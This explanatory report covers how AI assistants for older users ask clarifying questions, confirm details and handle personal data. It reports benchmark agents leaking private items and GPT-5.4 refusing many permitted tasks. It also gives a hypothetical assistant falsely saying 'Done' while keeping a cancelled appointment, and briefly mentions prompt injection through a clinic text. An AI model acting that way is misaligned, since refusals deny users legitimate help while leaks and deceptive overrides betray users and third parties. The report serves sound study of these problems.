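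Naming both choices is safer: "Anna your granddaughter, or Anna who used to live next door?" If the woman replies "yes", the assistant can tell that she misheard or misunderstood, and ask again. Survey research supports naming the choices. *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Construct-Specific Response Options* (2005) found that people answered agree/disagree questions less reliably than questions that listed the alternatives.

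### How many options to offer

Design guides for older users often recommend offering few spoken options at a time, to reduce the load on working memory. Confirming each choice is supposed to help too, because people hear the details again. Wolters and colleagues tested both ideas with the simulated appointment-booking service described earlier.

The study analysed bookings by 24 people aged 52 to 84 and 24 aged 18 to 29. Each person made nine bookings, each with a different version of the service. The versions offered one, two or four options at a time. With one option, the service asked whether the caller wanted to see the occupational therapist, and with four it named all the available health professionals in one question.

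The versions also differed in how they handled the caller's choices. Some asked the caller to confirm each choice before moving on ("Is that correct?"). Others repeated the choice in the next question ("When would you like to see the occupational therapist?"). The rest moved on without repeating the choice.

The table shows the median number of turns per booking, counting both the caller's and the system's. The first figure is for older callers and the second for younger ones. A booking without separate confirmations took at least eight turns.

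| Options at a time | Separate confirmation | Repeated in next question | Not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 27 / 23 | 13 / 17 | 15 / 15 |
| Two | 18.5 / 15 | 11 / 9 | 12 / 9 |
| Four | 19 / 14 | 10 / 9 | 10 / 9 |

The shorter dialogues worked as well as the longer ones. Neither the number of options nor the type of confirmation significantly affected success or satisfaction. Older callers booked the right health professional 91% of the time and younger callers 94%, and nobody booked a time they couldn't make.

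The researchers also tested whether callers remembered their appointments. They took away the callers' calendars, gave them a questionnaire that took about five minutes, and then asked for the health professional, day, time and place. Older people averaged 6.3 out of 7 and younger people 6.4. Fewer options and extra confirmations didn't help, even for people with the lowest working-memory scores. People who processed information more slowly remembered less, but working memory had no significant effect.

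Wolters and colleagues attribute this to the task. Callers had a calendar in front of them and only had to notice an option that fitted, so they could forget the others at once. A caller who heard one option at a time might have to reject several before a suitable one came up. Longer dialogues also give people more time to forget what they agreed at the start. In an earlier study the researchers cite, people with low working memory did worse with shorter menus, possibly because these made the whole call longer and more complicated.

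A caller choosing between four bus journeys with different departure times, changes and walking distances has to remember the journeys while comparing them, so offering two at a time may well be better. Wolters and colleagues also expect a heavier load when people have to plan around travel or waiting times.

The experiment has limits besides the hidden listener and the well-educated participants. Scores were so high that a small benefit to memory could have gone unnoticed. The researchers also excluded two people, aged 75 and 81, who couldn't complete the working-memory test and might have most needed shorter lists. They counted turns rather than minutes, though a question with four options takes longer to hear than a question with one.

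### Heard and seen lists

People can reread a list on a screen, but to remember a spoken list they have to repeat it silently while deciding what to choose. If they lose track, the assistant usually has to play the whole list again. Hearing loss makes spoken lists harder to use, because working out an unclear word takes attention away from the choice.

A question on a screen can offer more options than a spoken one, as long as the person can read them easily. Someone who reads slowly may find six written options harder than three spoken ones. If the device has a screen and a speaker, the assistant can read the options aloud and highlight each one as it reads, so the person can tap one without remembering or reading the whole list.

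Callers without a screen can still use a visual aid. Wolters and colleagues cite a study in which older people used telephone menus more successfully with a diagram of the menu in front of them. They also mention giving patients a small card that explains the rating scale for a phone questionnaire. A clinic could mail such a card with the appointment letter, using pictures for patients who read little.

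### How many questions to ask

People may welcome several questions when the subject matters to them. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Google team tested chatbots with people who had their own health questions. Ten people tried one version that answered immediately and another that first asked questions for at least four turns. Eight preferred the version that asked questions first. One said it felt more like talking to a doctor.

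The next version put its questions at the end or in the middle of long answers, and only one person in ten answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed the questions, and others didn't think they had to reply. One participant took them as "rhetorical questions to consider".

The team then moved the answers into a separate column, leaving only the conversation and the questions in the main one. Six people preferred this layout and four preferred a single column, including a 75-year-old woman who found it "less confusing". A simpler fix for such users would be to keep one column, shorten the answer and put a single question at the end.

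*Towards better health conversations* (Schaekermann and Sayres, 2025) describes a chatbot whose final version gave its best answer so far at every turn and asked up to three questions. In a trial with 130 people, participants found it more helpful than an ordinary Gemini chatbot and better at understanding their goals, but had no clear preference on ease of use or on which they would use next time. Most participants were 50 or younger and 61% had a degree, so the trial is weak evidence about older or low-literacy users. The two chatbots also differed in both layout and questions, so the trial can't separate the effects of each.

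Three questions in one turn may be fine on a screen, but they are hard to answer by voice because the person has to remember the second and third while answering the first. One participant in the dementia interviews complained about this and wanted the agent to break up questions with two or three parts. The assistant also can't tell which part of a two-part question a "yes" answers.

A study of software repairs suggests that a few well-chosen questions can help as much as a longer list. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a small model to ask about incomplete bug reports before a coding agent tried to fix the bugs. The agent fixed 22.4% of the bugs with no questions, 35.6% after GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions per report, and 36.8% after the small model asked an average of 3.0. It fixed 41.6% when given the complete reports.

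The small model's questions were hardly more answerable than GPT-5's, and the complete report contained answers to only about 37% of each model's questions. But the small model asked more about the error itself, which was the most useful information for the agent. Answerability still mattered, because when the researchers stopped rewarding answerable questions in training, the agent fixed only 24.4% of bugs. GPT-5 played the users in these tests, so the results don't show how much effort the questions would take a real person.

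### Using words the person knows

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also compared answerable questions with unanswerable ones. The answerable ones were usually about one small, definite thing that the user could see, copy or try. A user could answer "Which Python version?" but not "What is the optimal version?" An assistant for older people could likewise ask "What happens when you press the green button?" rather than "Is the app configured correctly?"

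In the diary study of requests for phone help, Sharifi and colleagues describe a person whose iPad showed a "Privacy Warning" for a Wi-Fi network. The model asked whether the network was at home, at work or in a public place, which takes no technical knowledge to answer. But when another person had a window that kept sliding off their laptop screen, it asked which operating system was installed. That person happened to know, but many people wouldn't.

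Repeating the person's own words often helps. If someone says their screen is "going dark", the assistant can ask, "When it goes dark, can you still see the writing?" If so, the phone is probably in dark mode, and if not, the screen may be switching itself off. The person can answer without having heard of either feature.

A question can also ask people to try something instead of remembering it. In an example that Sharifi and colleagues wrote for the model, the woman whose wolf videos no longer turned sideways was asked whether other apps had the same problem, and she said "I don't know." She could have answered if she had been asked, "Open a photo and turn your phone. Does the photo turn too?"

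Developers can check some of this automatically. Schneider and colleagues scored 102 survey questions on features that earlier research suggests make questions harder. These included a length of ten or more words, technical terms, negations such as "not" or "never", and words outside a list of about 3,000 that American fourth-graders generally understand. Scoring can identify bad questions, but a question that scores well may still be hard to answer. "Is Portrait Orientation Lock on?" has only five words, and the woman with the wolf videos probably couldn't have answered it.

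Whether a question is answerable also depends on the person. "What does the message say?" is a good question for most people, but not for someone who can't read the message. The assistant could instead offer to read it from a screenshot and explain how to take one.

### Turning the answers into a clear request

Sharifi and colleagues tested whether a few questions could turn older people's messages into requests that a search engine or a helper would understand. They used 48 requests from the diary study, all of them already solved and understandable without a screenshot.

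GPT-4o, a model from 2024, asked up to three follow-up questions about each request. The researchers answered from the conversations recorded in the diary study, or with "I do not know" if the conversations contained no answer. The model then rewrote the request as one or more short questions for a Google search. The researchers repeated the process with OS-ATLAS, a smaller model designed to operate apps. They checked the top 20 search results for a solution. The table gives the results as percentages of the 48 requests.

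| Solution found by search | Original request | GPT-4o's version | OS-ATLAS's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 35.4 | 68.8 | 35.4 |
| Partly correct | 2.1 | 22.9 | 10.4 |
| Incorrect | 62.5 | 8.3 | 54.2 |

GPT-4o's versions nearly doubled the share of correct solutions. The gain came partly from the answers to the follow-up questions and partly from the clearer wording, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The researchers also didn't ask GPT-4o to solve the original requests directly, so we can't tell how much the extra steps would help someone who uses a chatbot instead of a search engine.

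OS-ATLAS's results show that asking questions wasn't enough on its own. GPT-4o also didn't use some of the answers it got. The person with the sliding window said they had a MacBook running macOS Ventura, but the model's search question mentioned only "my laptop", so answering didn't help them.

The researchers then showed original and rewritten requests to 48 adults aged 19 to 47, most of whom had helped older people with technology. These participants said they understood 93.7% of the rewritten requests and 65.8% of the originals. But they saw only the 33 rewrites that experts had judged correct, about two-thirds of the total. They also always read the original first, which would have made the rewrite easier to understand, and nobody checked whether they had understood either version. The true benefit to helpers is therefore probably smaller.

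Thirty-four people aged 63 to 91 rated the model's follow-up questions. They said they could answer 79.8% of the time, "maybe" another 10.0%, and not the rest. People more skilled with mobile devices found the questions easier. The participants were imagining someone else's problem and didn't have to give an answer, so the figures measure confidence more than success.

The same group rated the model's solutions, which the paper's abstract describes as 94.7% "actionable". That figure combines the 81.6% of ratings that were "yes, I could follow this" with the 13.1% that were "maybe". The researchers included only solutions that experts had judged correct, and nobody had to carry them out. None of the participants was new to digital devices, and the study didn't measure literacy.

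The older people never saw the rewritten requests. Sharifi and colleagues argue that the same difficulties that made the original requests unclear would also make the rewrites hard to judge. That is plausible for technical wording. The woman with the wolf videos may not know whether she wants to "turn off Portrait Orientation Lock", but she can easily confirm that she wants the video to turn when she turns her phone. When an assistant checks its understanding, it should describe the result the person wants rather than the setting that produces it.

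### Reading the answer back

In the appointment-booking experiment, confirming each step separately added little when the system understood nearly everything. All nine versions of the service, including those that didn't repeat the caller's choices at each step, ended by stating the health professional, day, time and place. The experiment therefore didn't test leaving out the final summary, and it doesn't show that an assistant can avoid reading back details altogether.

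Wolters and colleagues recommend separate confirmations when a speech recogniser's confidence is low or the caller asks for them. Repeating a choice inside the next question is quicker, but the caller may not notice a mistake. Callers who do notice may correct it with a long, carefully pronounced sentence, which systems trained on normal speech recognise less accurately.

Answering questions can also make people less careful about checking the result. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 adults with an average age of 34 used an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. The researchers planted a mistake in two of the three recommendations each person received. For example, the buyer needed the lock installed within a week, but the recommended one would take two weeks to arrive.

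People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. They also spent less time reading them, an average of 55 seconds instead of 81. Some of the extra trust was reasonable, because their recommendations matched the preferences they had given, while the other group's matched only by chance. But people who had answered questions were more likely to accept a mistake if it concerned a topic the assistant had asked about (60%) than if it didn't (43%). Being asked about installation seems to have reassured them that the assistant had taken care of it.

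The assistant should therefore read back the important details of the whole request, not just the latest answer. Suppose the woman with the doctor's appointment has just said she means her heart specialist. "Heart doctor, got it" would leave the day and time unchecked. "Heart doctor, Friday at two. I'll remind you on Thursday at six" gives her a chance to catch any mistake, and it takes only a few seconds.

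If the assistant ends with "Is that right?", the person may again say "yes" automatically. For a detail such as a phone number, the assistant could ask the person to repeat it, then compare the two versions. That takes more effort, so it makes sense only when a mistake would be serious.

### One question, asked three ways

The woman in the diary study who was watching a cooking video wrote that she "can't understand what they're saying", which could be a problem with the sound or the language. A poor clarifying question would be:

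"Could you clarify whether the issue relates to the audio output, the language of the content, or the availability of captions?"

This question is long and full of technical words. It also mixes two possible causes with a possible solution. Someone who can't hear the cook and someone who doesn't speak the cook's language might both want captions without knowing the word. It is better for the assistant to ask what she notices and then suggest the solution itself. The versions below are untested drafts.

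| Situation | Question | How she answers |
|---|---|---|
| Voice only | "Is it hard to hear them, or are they speaking another language?" | In her own words |
| Screen | "What makes the video hard to understand?" | Large buttons: "Hard to hear", "They talk too fast", "Another language", "Something else" |
| She cannot read | The voice question, with a picture of an ear and one of two people talking that light up in turn | By speaking or touching a picture |

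The spoken version has only two choices because she has to remember them, while the buttons stay on the screen. She may still give an answer that isn't on the list, such as "It's his accent", and the assistant should accept it. If she just says "yes", it can ask something simpler: "What language are they speaking?"

If the video is hard to hear, the assistant can turn up the volume without asking anything else, since the user can easily turn it down again. If the sound is still unclear, it can offer to "put the words on the screen". If the cook is speaking another language, it can offer the words in the user's language. Captions won't help if she can't read, so the assistant should look for a version spoken in her language, find another video of the same dish, or explain the recipe aloud one step at a time.

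## Using messages, photos and past conversations to fill gaps

An assistant can sometimes spare users a question by checking what they have done before. When the woman asks her phone to send Sunday's photo to Anna, the assistant could count how many photos she has sent to each Anna, without reading any messages. If the granddaughter has received 40 and the former neighbour none, the granddaughter is a fairly safe guess.

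Using messages, photos and past conversations helps most when a question would be hard for the user to read, hear or answer. But it exposes more of the user's personal data to the assistant, and possibly to the company that runs it and anyone who later sees or hears the reply. Much of that data is also about other people, such as a neighbour who sent a message or grandchildren in a photo, who never agreed to let an assistant look through it.

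Personal context can also mislead an assistant. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, warns that Google's assistant might see hundreds of photos of a user at a golf course and assume that he loves golf, when he goes only because of his son. It may also miss changes in relationships, such as a divorce. For many older users, the change will be a death. Many of a widow's photos and old calendar entries may include her husband, and an assistant that relies on them could suggest a restaurant for their anniversary.

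### What current assistants can read

Apple and Google both launched assistants in 2026 that search a person's own data. Siri AI, which Apple (2026) announced in June, can find a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message, a hotel confirmation number in an old email or photos from a recent trip. It can also answer questions about whatever is on the screen. Google's version is a Gemini feature called Personal Intelligence. Woodward describes asking Gemini for his licence plate number at a tyre shop, and Gemini read it from one of his photos.

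The table draws on the two companies' own pages and, for the iPhone settings, also on Klosowski's *How to Limit What Apple's New Siri AI Can Access* (2026) and Adorno's *5 Essential Siri AI Privacy Settings You Need To Change* (2026).

| | Siri AI | Gemini with Personal Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| What it can read | Messages, emails, photos, the screen, and other apps whose makers have connected them to the phone's search index | Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Google Photos, YouTube history, saved data from Search and Maps, and past Gemini chats |
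| What is on by default | Once the user enables Siri AI, it has broad access, which the user can then restrict | Nothing until the user connects an app; after that, every new chat uses the connected data |
| How to withdraw access | Remove individual apps in the settings, or turn Siri off | Disconnect an app in the settings, or switch the feature off for one chat |

Siri AI has also merged with Spotlight, the iPhone's search box. Klosowski points out that someone who pulls down on the screen to look for a contact is now using Siri as well, perhaps without realising it.

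"Off by default" has exceptions at Google too. According to a separate Google help page, some apps work with Gemini automatically until the user disconnects them. Techlicious reports on a California class action alleging that Google secretly turned Gemini on for everyone's Gmail, Chat and Meet accounts. The title of Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence* suggests that users who leave that feature off may also have to refuse it more than once. Someone who tends to agree to on-screen suggestions may eventually say yes just to stop being asked.

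The two companies handle the data differently. According to Apple, the search index stays on the device. Some requests go to Apple's servers, where the company says it neither stores nor can access the personal data. Users can check which requests have left the phone, but they have to switch on a log and export a file, according to Apple's privacy page, which is little help to someone who struggles to read a text message. Google already has the emails and photos on its servers. Woodward says that Google doesn't train Gemini directly on them, but does train it on some prompts and replies after filtering or obscuring personal details. Apple began asking users to opt in to training on their data with iOS 27, the current iPhone software, according to AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026).

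Making an assistant forget something can take more than one step. On its help page, Google tells users to disconnect the app that contains the information and delete every chat that mentions it. If they do only one of these, Gemini may still find the information in the app or in an old chat, because an answer that includes the information creates a new copy of it. Engadget's *How to use the new Siri app in iOS 27* notes that Siri conversations sync by default to every device on the same account, so a copy in a conversation also appears on those devices.

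The people who would gain most from an assistant that looks things up are among those least able to limit what it can access, because all these controls are in written menus. To disconnect Google Photos, for example, a person has to tap their profile picture, "Personal Intelligence", "Connected Apps" and then the right switch.

### Contextual integrity

Privacy settings usually treat data as either available or secret, but people share a fact with some people and not others. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of contextual integrity holds that each flow of information should be judged by the norms of its original setting. The theory describes a flow by five parameters, listed here as given in *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026). The example is a text from a heart clinic to the woman.

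| Parameter | In the clinic's text |
|---|---|
| Sender | The clinic |
| Recipient | The woman |
| Data subject (the person the information is about) | The woman |
| Information type | The date and time of a heart appointment |
| Transmission principle (the terms on which it is shared) | In confidence, so that she can attend |

Changing one parameter can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. If the assistant forwards the text to her bridge group, the recipient changes. If a company uses the text to sell her heart supplements, the transmission principle changes, even if the company already had the text on its servers. Woodward presents it as an advantage that the data "already lives at Google", so users needn't send it elsewhere. That does mean fewer companies hold the data, but under contextual integrity, whether a flow is acceptable also depends on what the data is used for.

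An assistant needs one permission to read a user's messages when answering her questions and another to pass their contents on to someone else. A woman may be happy for the assistant to find her appointment time in a text from her clinic but not for it to tell her daughter.

The same distinction helps with other people's data. Suppose the woman's friend Joan has sent her a message about having cancer treatment. Joan expects the woman to read it, and probably wouldn't mind if software on the phone found it when the woman asked, "What time did Joan say she'd come?" Joan might well mind if the assistant stored "Joan has cancer" as a fact about the woman's friends, or mentioned it in a message to a neighbour. The woman can agree to an assistant reading her own messages, but she can't consent on Joan's behalf to it storing or sharing Joan's diagnosis.

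Photos raise a similar problem. Before Gemini can personalise its answers with Google Photos, the user must turn on face grouping, choose which face is theirs, and let the software estimate where photos were taken. Face grouping also covers relatives and friends, who have no part in that decision.

People who rely on speech face a further risk, because others nearby may overhear the assistant's answers. "Your heart clinic appointment is on Friday" is fine in an empty kitchen but perhaps not on a bus. The assistant could say "Friday at two" and mention the clinic only if the user asks.

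### What happens when a request is vague

An assistant with access to personal data may respond to an underspecified request by sharing too much. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) introduces AgentCIBench, a test of this problem with 117 scenarios set in simulated apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. Each scenario gives the agent a task and a recipient, along with items that its message must include and items that it must not. A program and a language model then check the message for both kinds of item.

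Of the 117 scenarios, 75 are classed as *task-ambiguity overshare*. In these, the user says something like "summarise my list" without specifying which items, and the agent has to work out which ones suit the recipient. Many agents pass on everything they can see.

In one example, a user who was going out asked the agent to check the to-do list and send Nora a quick status update with the remaining items. Claude Opus 4.7 sent all 12, including errands involving a plumber, a vet and a dry-cleaner. This matched the literal request, but someone who wants a status update probably doesn't need to hear about the vet, and the agent could have asked which items to include.

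The other two categories test whether agents leave out private items next to the ones they need, and whether they adapt what they share to the recipient. Across all three categories, the 15 agents leaked at least one forbidden item in 67.9% of scenarios on average. The table shows six of the agents.

| Agent | Included everything needed, % | Leaked, all scenarios, % | Leaked, vague requests, % | Refused, % |
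|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2 | 13.7 | 9.3 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4 | 18.8 | 18.7 | 41.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1 | 46.2 | 46.7 | 15.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43.6 | 62.4 | 81.3 | 22.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 82.1 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 0.0 |

(The paper labels the vague-request figures as excluding refusals, but they only match the overall rates if refusals are included.)

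Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best at including what the recipient needed, although it was the worst at withholding unnecessary information. A user who checked only whether the task got done would not notice these leaks. GPT-5.4 leaked little overall, partly because it refused many tasks, but it leaked in 32.4% of the tasks it attempted.

These rates can help compare agents, but they are a poor guide to how often assistants leak information in everyday use, because Goel and Gurevych selected the scenarios to provoke leaks. They started from 28 ordinary requests and had software rewrite them repeatedly. The software tried each version on other agents and favoured those in which an agent completed the task but also disclosed something inappropriate. Goel and Gurevych also decided which items were inappropriate, and they note that such judgements vary between cultures and users.

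Two of the agents also leaked information when they had to operate the apps themselves. On 50 of the scenarios, Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced something, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked in 8 of 10. These samples are very small because most of the other runs ended before the agent had sent anything.

Goel and Gurevych then tried three sets of instructions on three models. The first told the agent to read only the fields it needed and ignore neighbouring items. The second gave it four checks, including whether each item was necessary and suited the recipient. The third told it to name the recipient, and what would be appropriate for that person, before writing. On the tasks the agents attempted, average leakage fell from 51.7% to between 15.8% and 19.0%. The agents also included the necessary information more often, by 16 to 23 percentage points.

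A separate filter that removed private details from finished messages worked much worse. It reduced leaks, but the share of messages with everything the recipient needed fell from 63.3% to 22.5%. The filter had no information about the task, so it couldn't separate the details that mattered from those that didn't.

### Checking a plan before sharing

PrivacyFlow, the system that Staab and colleagues designed, goes further by having the agent plan what it will share before it acts. It works in six steps:

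1. It rates the sensitivity of the data, from public facts up to private information about other people. It also looks for data moving between settings, such as family news going into a public post.
2. It plans the task. For each piece of data, it notes whom the data is about, who created it and why, who would receive it, and what each recipient already knows.
3. It works out what each recipient could deduce from the new information.
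4. It compares every planned flow with the norms of the setting the data came from.
5. It decides whether to proceed, block the action or consult the user. It can also send the plan back with advice to leave something out, make it less precise or mask it.
6. A separate agent carries out the approved plan. It treats the plan as guidance, so it can still depart from it.

Suppose the woman says, "Tell the bridge group I can't make Friday." The group only needs to know that she isn't coming. If the assistant adds a seemingly harmless detail, such as "because of an appointment with Dr Shah", a player who is also Dr Shah's patient could work out that the woman has a heart problem. The assistant should catch this at step 3.

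The researchers tested the system on 986 sequences of about six tasks each, involving email, calendars, notes and social media. They too made the tasks harder on purpose, for example by placing private facts next to useful ones and making requests vague. The table gives percentages of sequences.

| Model | No leak, ordinary agent | No leak, PrivacyFlow | No leak and every task fully done, ordinary agent | No leak and every task fully done, PrivacyFlow |
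|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6 | 81.7 | 21.1 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9 | 75.1 | 46.1 | 54.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.8 | 68.8 | 32.9 | 42.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3 | 75.3 | 26.8 | 19.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 | 58.8 | 7.7 | 15.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.6 | 69.8 | 9.5 | 12.4 |

The risk of a leak accumulates over a series of tasks. The ordinary version of Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 89.5% of individual tasks without a leak. If leaks were independent, it would complete six tasks in a row without one about 51% of the time (0.895⁶), which is close to the 52.9% in the table. An assistant that someone uses every day will carry out far more than six tasks.

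PrivacyFlow prevented many leaks with every model, but it often made them worse at completing the task. With GPT-5.4, the share of sequences that were both leak-free and fully completed fell. Most of the new failures the researchers examined with Gemini 3.8 Flash were incomplete actions, such as a message missing an important detail. PrivacyFlow also made that model take nearly four times as long, and a long silence is a problem in a spoken conversation.

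Telling an agent to protect the user's privacy did almost nothing in this test. The share of tasks without a leak changed by at most 3.2 points, and with Gemini 3.8 Flash it fell. AgentCIBench found large gains, but with instructions that were much more specific about what the agent should check. The tests also differ, since most AgentCIBench tasks require a single message and give the agent all the data at the start. A developer probably shouldn't expect much from a general reminder about privacy.

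Gemini 3.8 Flash consulted the user on 3.1% of tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 25.3% and GPT-5.4 on 89.4%. GPT-5.4's scores rose to near perfect when every approved request counted as a success, but the "user" was another language model that accepted almost everything. A real person who says yes to five privacy questions in a row may not be considering each one.

*Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment* (Flemings, Yi and colleagues, 2025) proposes reducing such questions by reusing a person's earlier decisions. If a user has let a bank have their full social security number to open an account, the agent can infer that they would let the same bank have part of it for the same purpose. If no earlier decision answers the question, the agent asks the user. On data about smart homes and education, this method made up to 40.6% fewer errors in recognising what users would approve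 than a language model that was only given the past decisions.

The method depends on the person having understood their earlier decisions. If a man once said "yes" because he hadn't understood the question, the agent would treat that as a precedent and apply it again without asking. An assistant could reduce this risk by reusing a permission only after the person has seen or heard what it led to.

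AgentCIBench and the PrivacyFlow test both score what agents send out. They don't penalise an agent for reading a whole inbox to find one date, so they don't show whether assistants read more than a request warrants.

### What older adults say they accept

*Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how comfortable 80 people aged 65 to 80 said they were with different uses of their data. All of them were recruited online and fluent in English.

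The participants used a voice assistant called ARC for three days of conversations about health and daily life. They then rated how comfortable they were with different uses of their data, from 1 (very uncomfortable) to 7 (very comfortable). The average was 5.50 for the assistant using their data to personalise its support, 5.28 for sharing data through the assistant with clinicians, and 5.05 for sharing it with care partners, such as a relative or home aide.

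The kind of data mattered more than who received it. Basic facts such as age averaged 5.89, voice recordings 4.90, and the life stories people had told the assistant 4.59. Viranda and colleagues recommend letting people set separate permissions for what the assistant uses and what it shares, and change them later. For example, someone might let the assistant use their sleep data but keep that data out of summaries for a care partner.

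The differences between recipients were small, and the timing could explain part of them. Participants rated sharing information with people on the second day and letting the assistant use it on the third, when they knew the assistant better. Nearly nine in ten had already used a chatbot based on a language model, so they were probably more at ease with the technology than most people their age. The study didn't ask about searching messages, emails or photos.

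Viranda and colleagues cite earlier research in which people said they were comfortable with voice assistants but understood little about how the assistants collect and share data. In other studies they cite, older adults' willingness to share depended on the context, as it did in this study. A general "yes" to personalisation is therefore weak evidence that a person would want the assistant to read a particular message.

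### Asking permission without a written notice

A person who can't read a privacy notice can still decide whether an assistant may look at her messages. She needs to know what it will look at, why, and who else will find out, and she needs an easy way to refuse. None of the studies described here tested how to ask for this consent, so the suggestions below rest on evidence about asking questions in general.

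The best time to ask for access is when the assistant first needs the data, because the purpose is then obvious. On a screen that offers to "connect all" apps, users have to agree to uses they haven't encountered yet. The assistant could instead ask, "Your appointment isn't in your calendar. Shall I look in the clinic's texts, or would you rather look yourself?" This question names one source and one purpose, and because it offers two choices, an automatic "yes" is easier to spot.

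For broader permission, the assistant could check that the user has understood by asking what they expect to happen: "If you ask me about an appointment next week, where will I look?" If the user says "in my calendar" after just agreeing to let the assistant read their texts, the assistant should explain again. This takes effort, so it makes sense for a lasting permission but not for a single search.

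She also has to be able to change her mind by speaking, because sending her to a settings menu would make refusing much harder than agreeing. Saying "Stop looking at my messages" should work at once, and the assistant should confirm the result in a sentence. If deleting the old answers takes a separate step, the assistant should offer to do that too.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, supports much of this. It requires consent to be informed, specific and as easy to withdraw as to give. Its preamble says that a spoken statement can count as consent but silence cannot. An assistant therefore doesn't obtain consent by announcing a search and waiting two seconds for an objection. The announcement is useful only if the user has already given permission for that kind of search.

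### Data minimisation

The GDPR's principle of *data minimisation* also requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. It applies to organisations that decide how to use the data, not to a woman looking through her own phone. These products can also operate where the GDPR doesn't apply, since Google launched Personal Intelligence in the United States and Apple has held Siri AI back from iPhones in the EU for now. The principle is still a good standard for designing a search.

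When the woman asks about an appointment, the purpose is to tell her when it is. Her upcoming medical appointments are relevant, but last year's aren't. A text from the clinic may be necessary if the calendar has no entry, but her daughter's messages probably aren't. "Adequate" means the assistant must also use enough data. If the clinic has moved the appointment and the assistant looks only at an old calendar entry, it will give her the wrong time.

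Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, describe a workshop where 30 experts discussed how to trace an agent's mistakes. Investigators need a log of what the agent did, but a medical assistant's log may contain intimate details about patients. Jenkins and colleagues suggest layered logs, limits on who can open them, and different retention rules for routine data and for evidence of a fault. For the appointment, the assistant could record that it searched the clinic's texts on Tuesday morning to find a date, without copying the texts into the log.

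### "When is my appointment?"

The assistant can answer this question by checking the least revealing source first and stopping once it has a reliable answer. The wording in the table is an untested draft.

| Where it looks | What it says | What this reveals to it | What it should not infer or keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| This conversation | "You told me Friday at two." | Nothing new | That she has a memory problem because she asked again |
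| The calendar | "Your calendar says Friday at two, at the heart clinic." | The clinic's name, and perhaps nearby entries such as "Take Joan to chemotherapy" | A diagnosis, or anything about Joan |
| The clinic's texts | "It isn't in your calendar. I'll look in the heart clinic's texts." | Other messages from the clinic, perhaps about test results or a bill | Anything except the date, time and place |
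| A question to her | "I can't find it. Do you have a letter or a card from the clinic?" | Whatever she chooses to say or show | A copy of the letter, unless she asks for one |

If a user asks the time of an appointment and she mentioned it a few minutes ago, the assistant can repeat what she said. But she may be asking because she isn't sure she got it right, and repeating her own words wouldn't confirm it. The assistant can say "You told me" to make clear that it hasn't checked anywhere else, then offer to look in the calendar.

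The calendar search should cover only upcoming medical appointments. If it finds two, the assistant can say, "The heart clinic on Friday at two, and the eye clinic on the twentieth," instead of asking which one she means. Hearing both probably takes her less effort than answering a question, and she may have forgotten one of them.

She has already allowed the assistant to search the clinic's texts, so it can tell her it is searching them and go ahead. It should look only at messages from the clinic's known number over the past few weeks, and take the date from the most recent one that mentions an appointment. A text that claims to come from the clinic could be a scam, or could contain hidden instructions to the assistant. Jenkins and colleagues list this second kind of attack, called *prompt injection*, among the main threats to AI agents. The assistant should read the messages for the date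 and never act on instructions in them.

The assistant sometimes needs to look beyond a calendar entry, because clinics change appointment times and missing a heart appointment could do real harm. If she has given permission, checking once for a more recent text is a small intrusion compared with a wasted journey. The assistant can then tell her, "Your calendar says Friday, but the clinic texted on Tuesday to move it to Monday at ten." Naming both sources lets her notice if the text was about a different appointment.

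If none of this works, the assistant has to ask. "Which appointment do you mean?" would help only if her answer gave the assistant somewhere new to look. Asking whether she has an appointment letter or card is more likely to turn up the date. If she reads with difficulty, she can hold it up to the camera and have the assistant read out the date. The rest of the letter may describe her condition, and the assistant should not read that part aloud unless she wants to hear it.

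Once she has her answer, the assistant can discard the search results. Some older users want an assistant to remember earlier conversations, so it could offer to put the appointment in her calendar or to remember that "the doctor" usually means the heart specialist. Either would save her a question next time without requiring the assistant to keep the clinic's messages.

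## Helping without overriding the user's choice

An assistant may understand a request and still have reason to think the user would be better off with something else. Suppose a woman has just heard that her heart appointment is on Friday at two, and says, "Cancel it." The assistant can ask whether she would like another day, because that helps it find out what she wants. But if it steers her towards keeping the appointment because heart checks are good for people, it replaces what she wants with what would be good for her.

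### What counts as paternalism

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls an act paternalistic if it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, the person has not consented to it, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will do that person good. If a user asked an assistant to cancel her appointment and it said "Done" but secretly kept it, the assistant would meet all three conditions, since Dworkin counts lying as a clear case of interference. But if the clinic accepts cancellations only by phone, the assistant isn't being paternalistic when it tells her she will have to ring.

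Dworkin asks whether the word "only" makes the last condition too strict, because people often act for several reasons. A developer might add a warning partly to protect users and partly to avoid lawsuits. Read literally, the definition would exclude that warning, although it gets in the user's way just as much as one added only to protect them.

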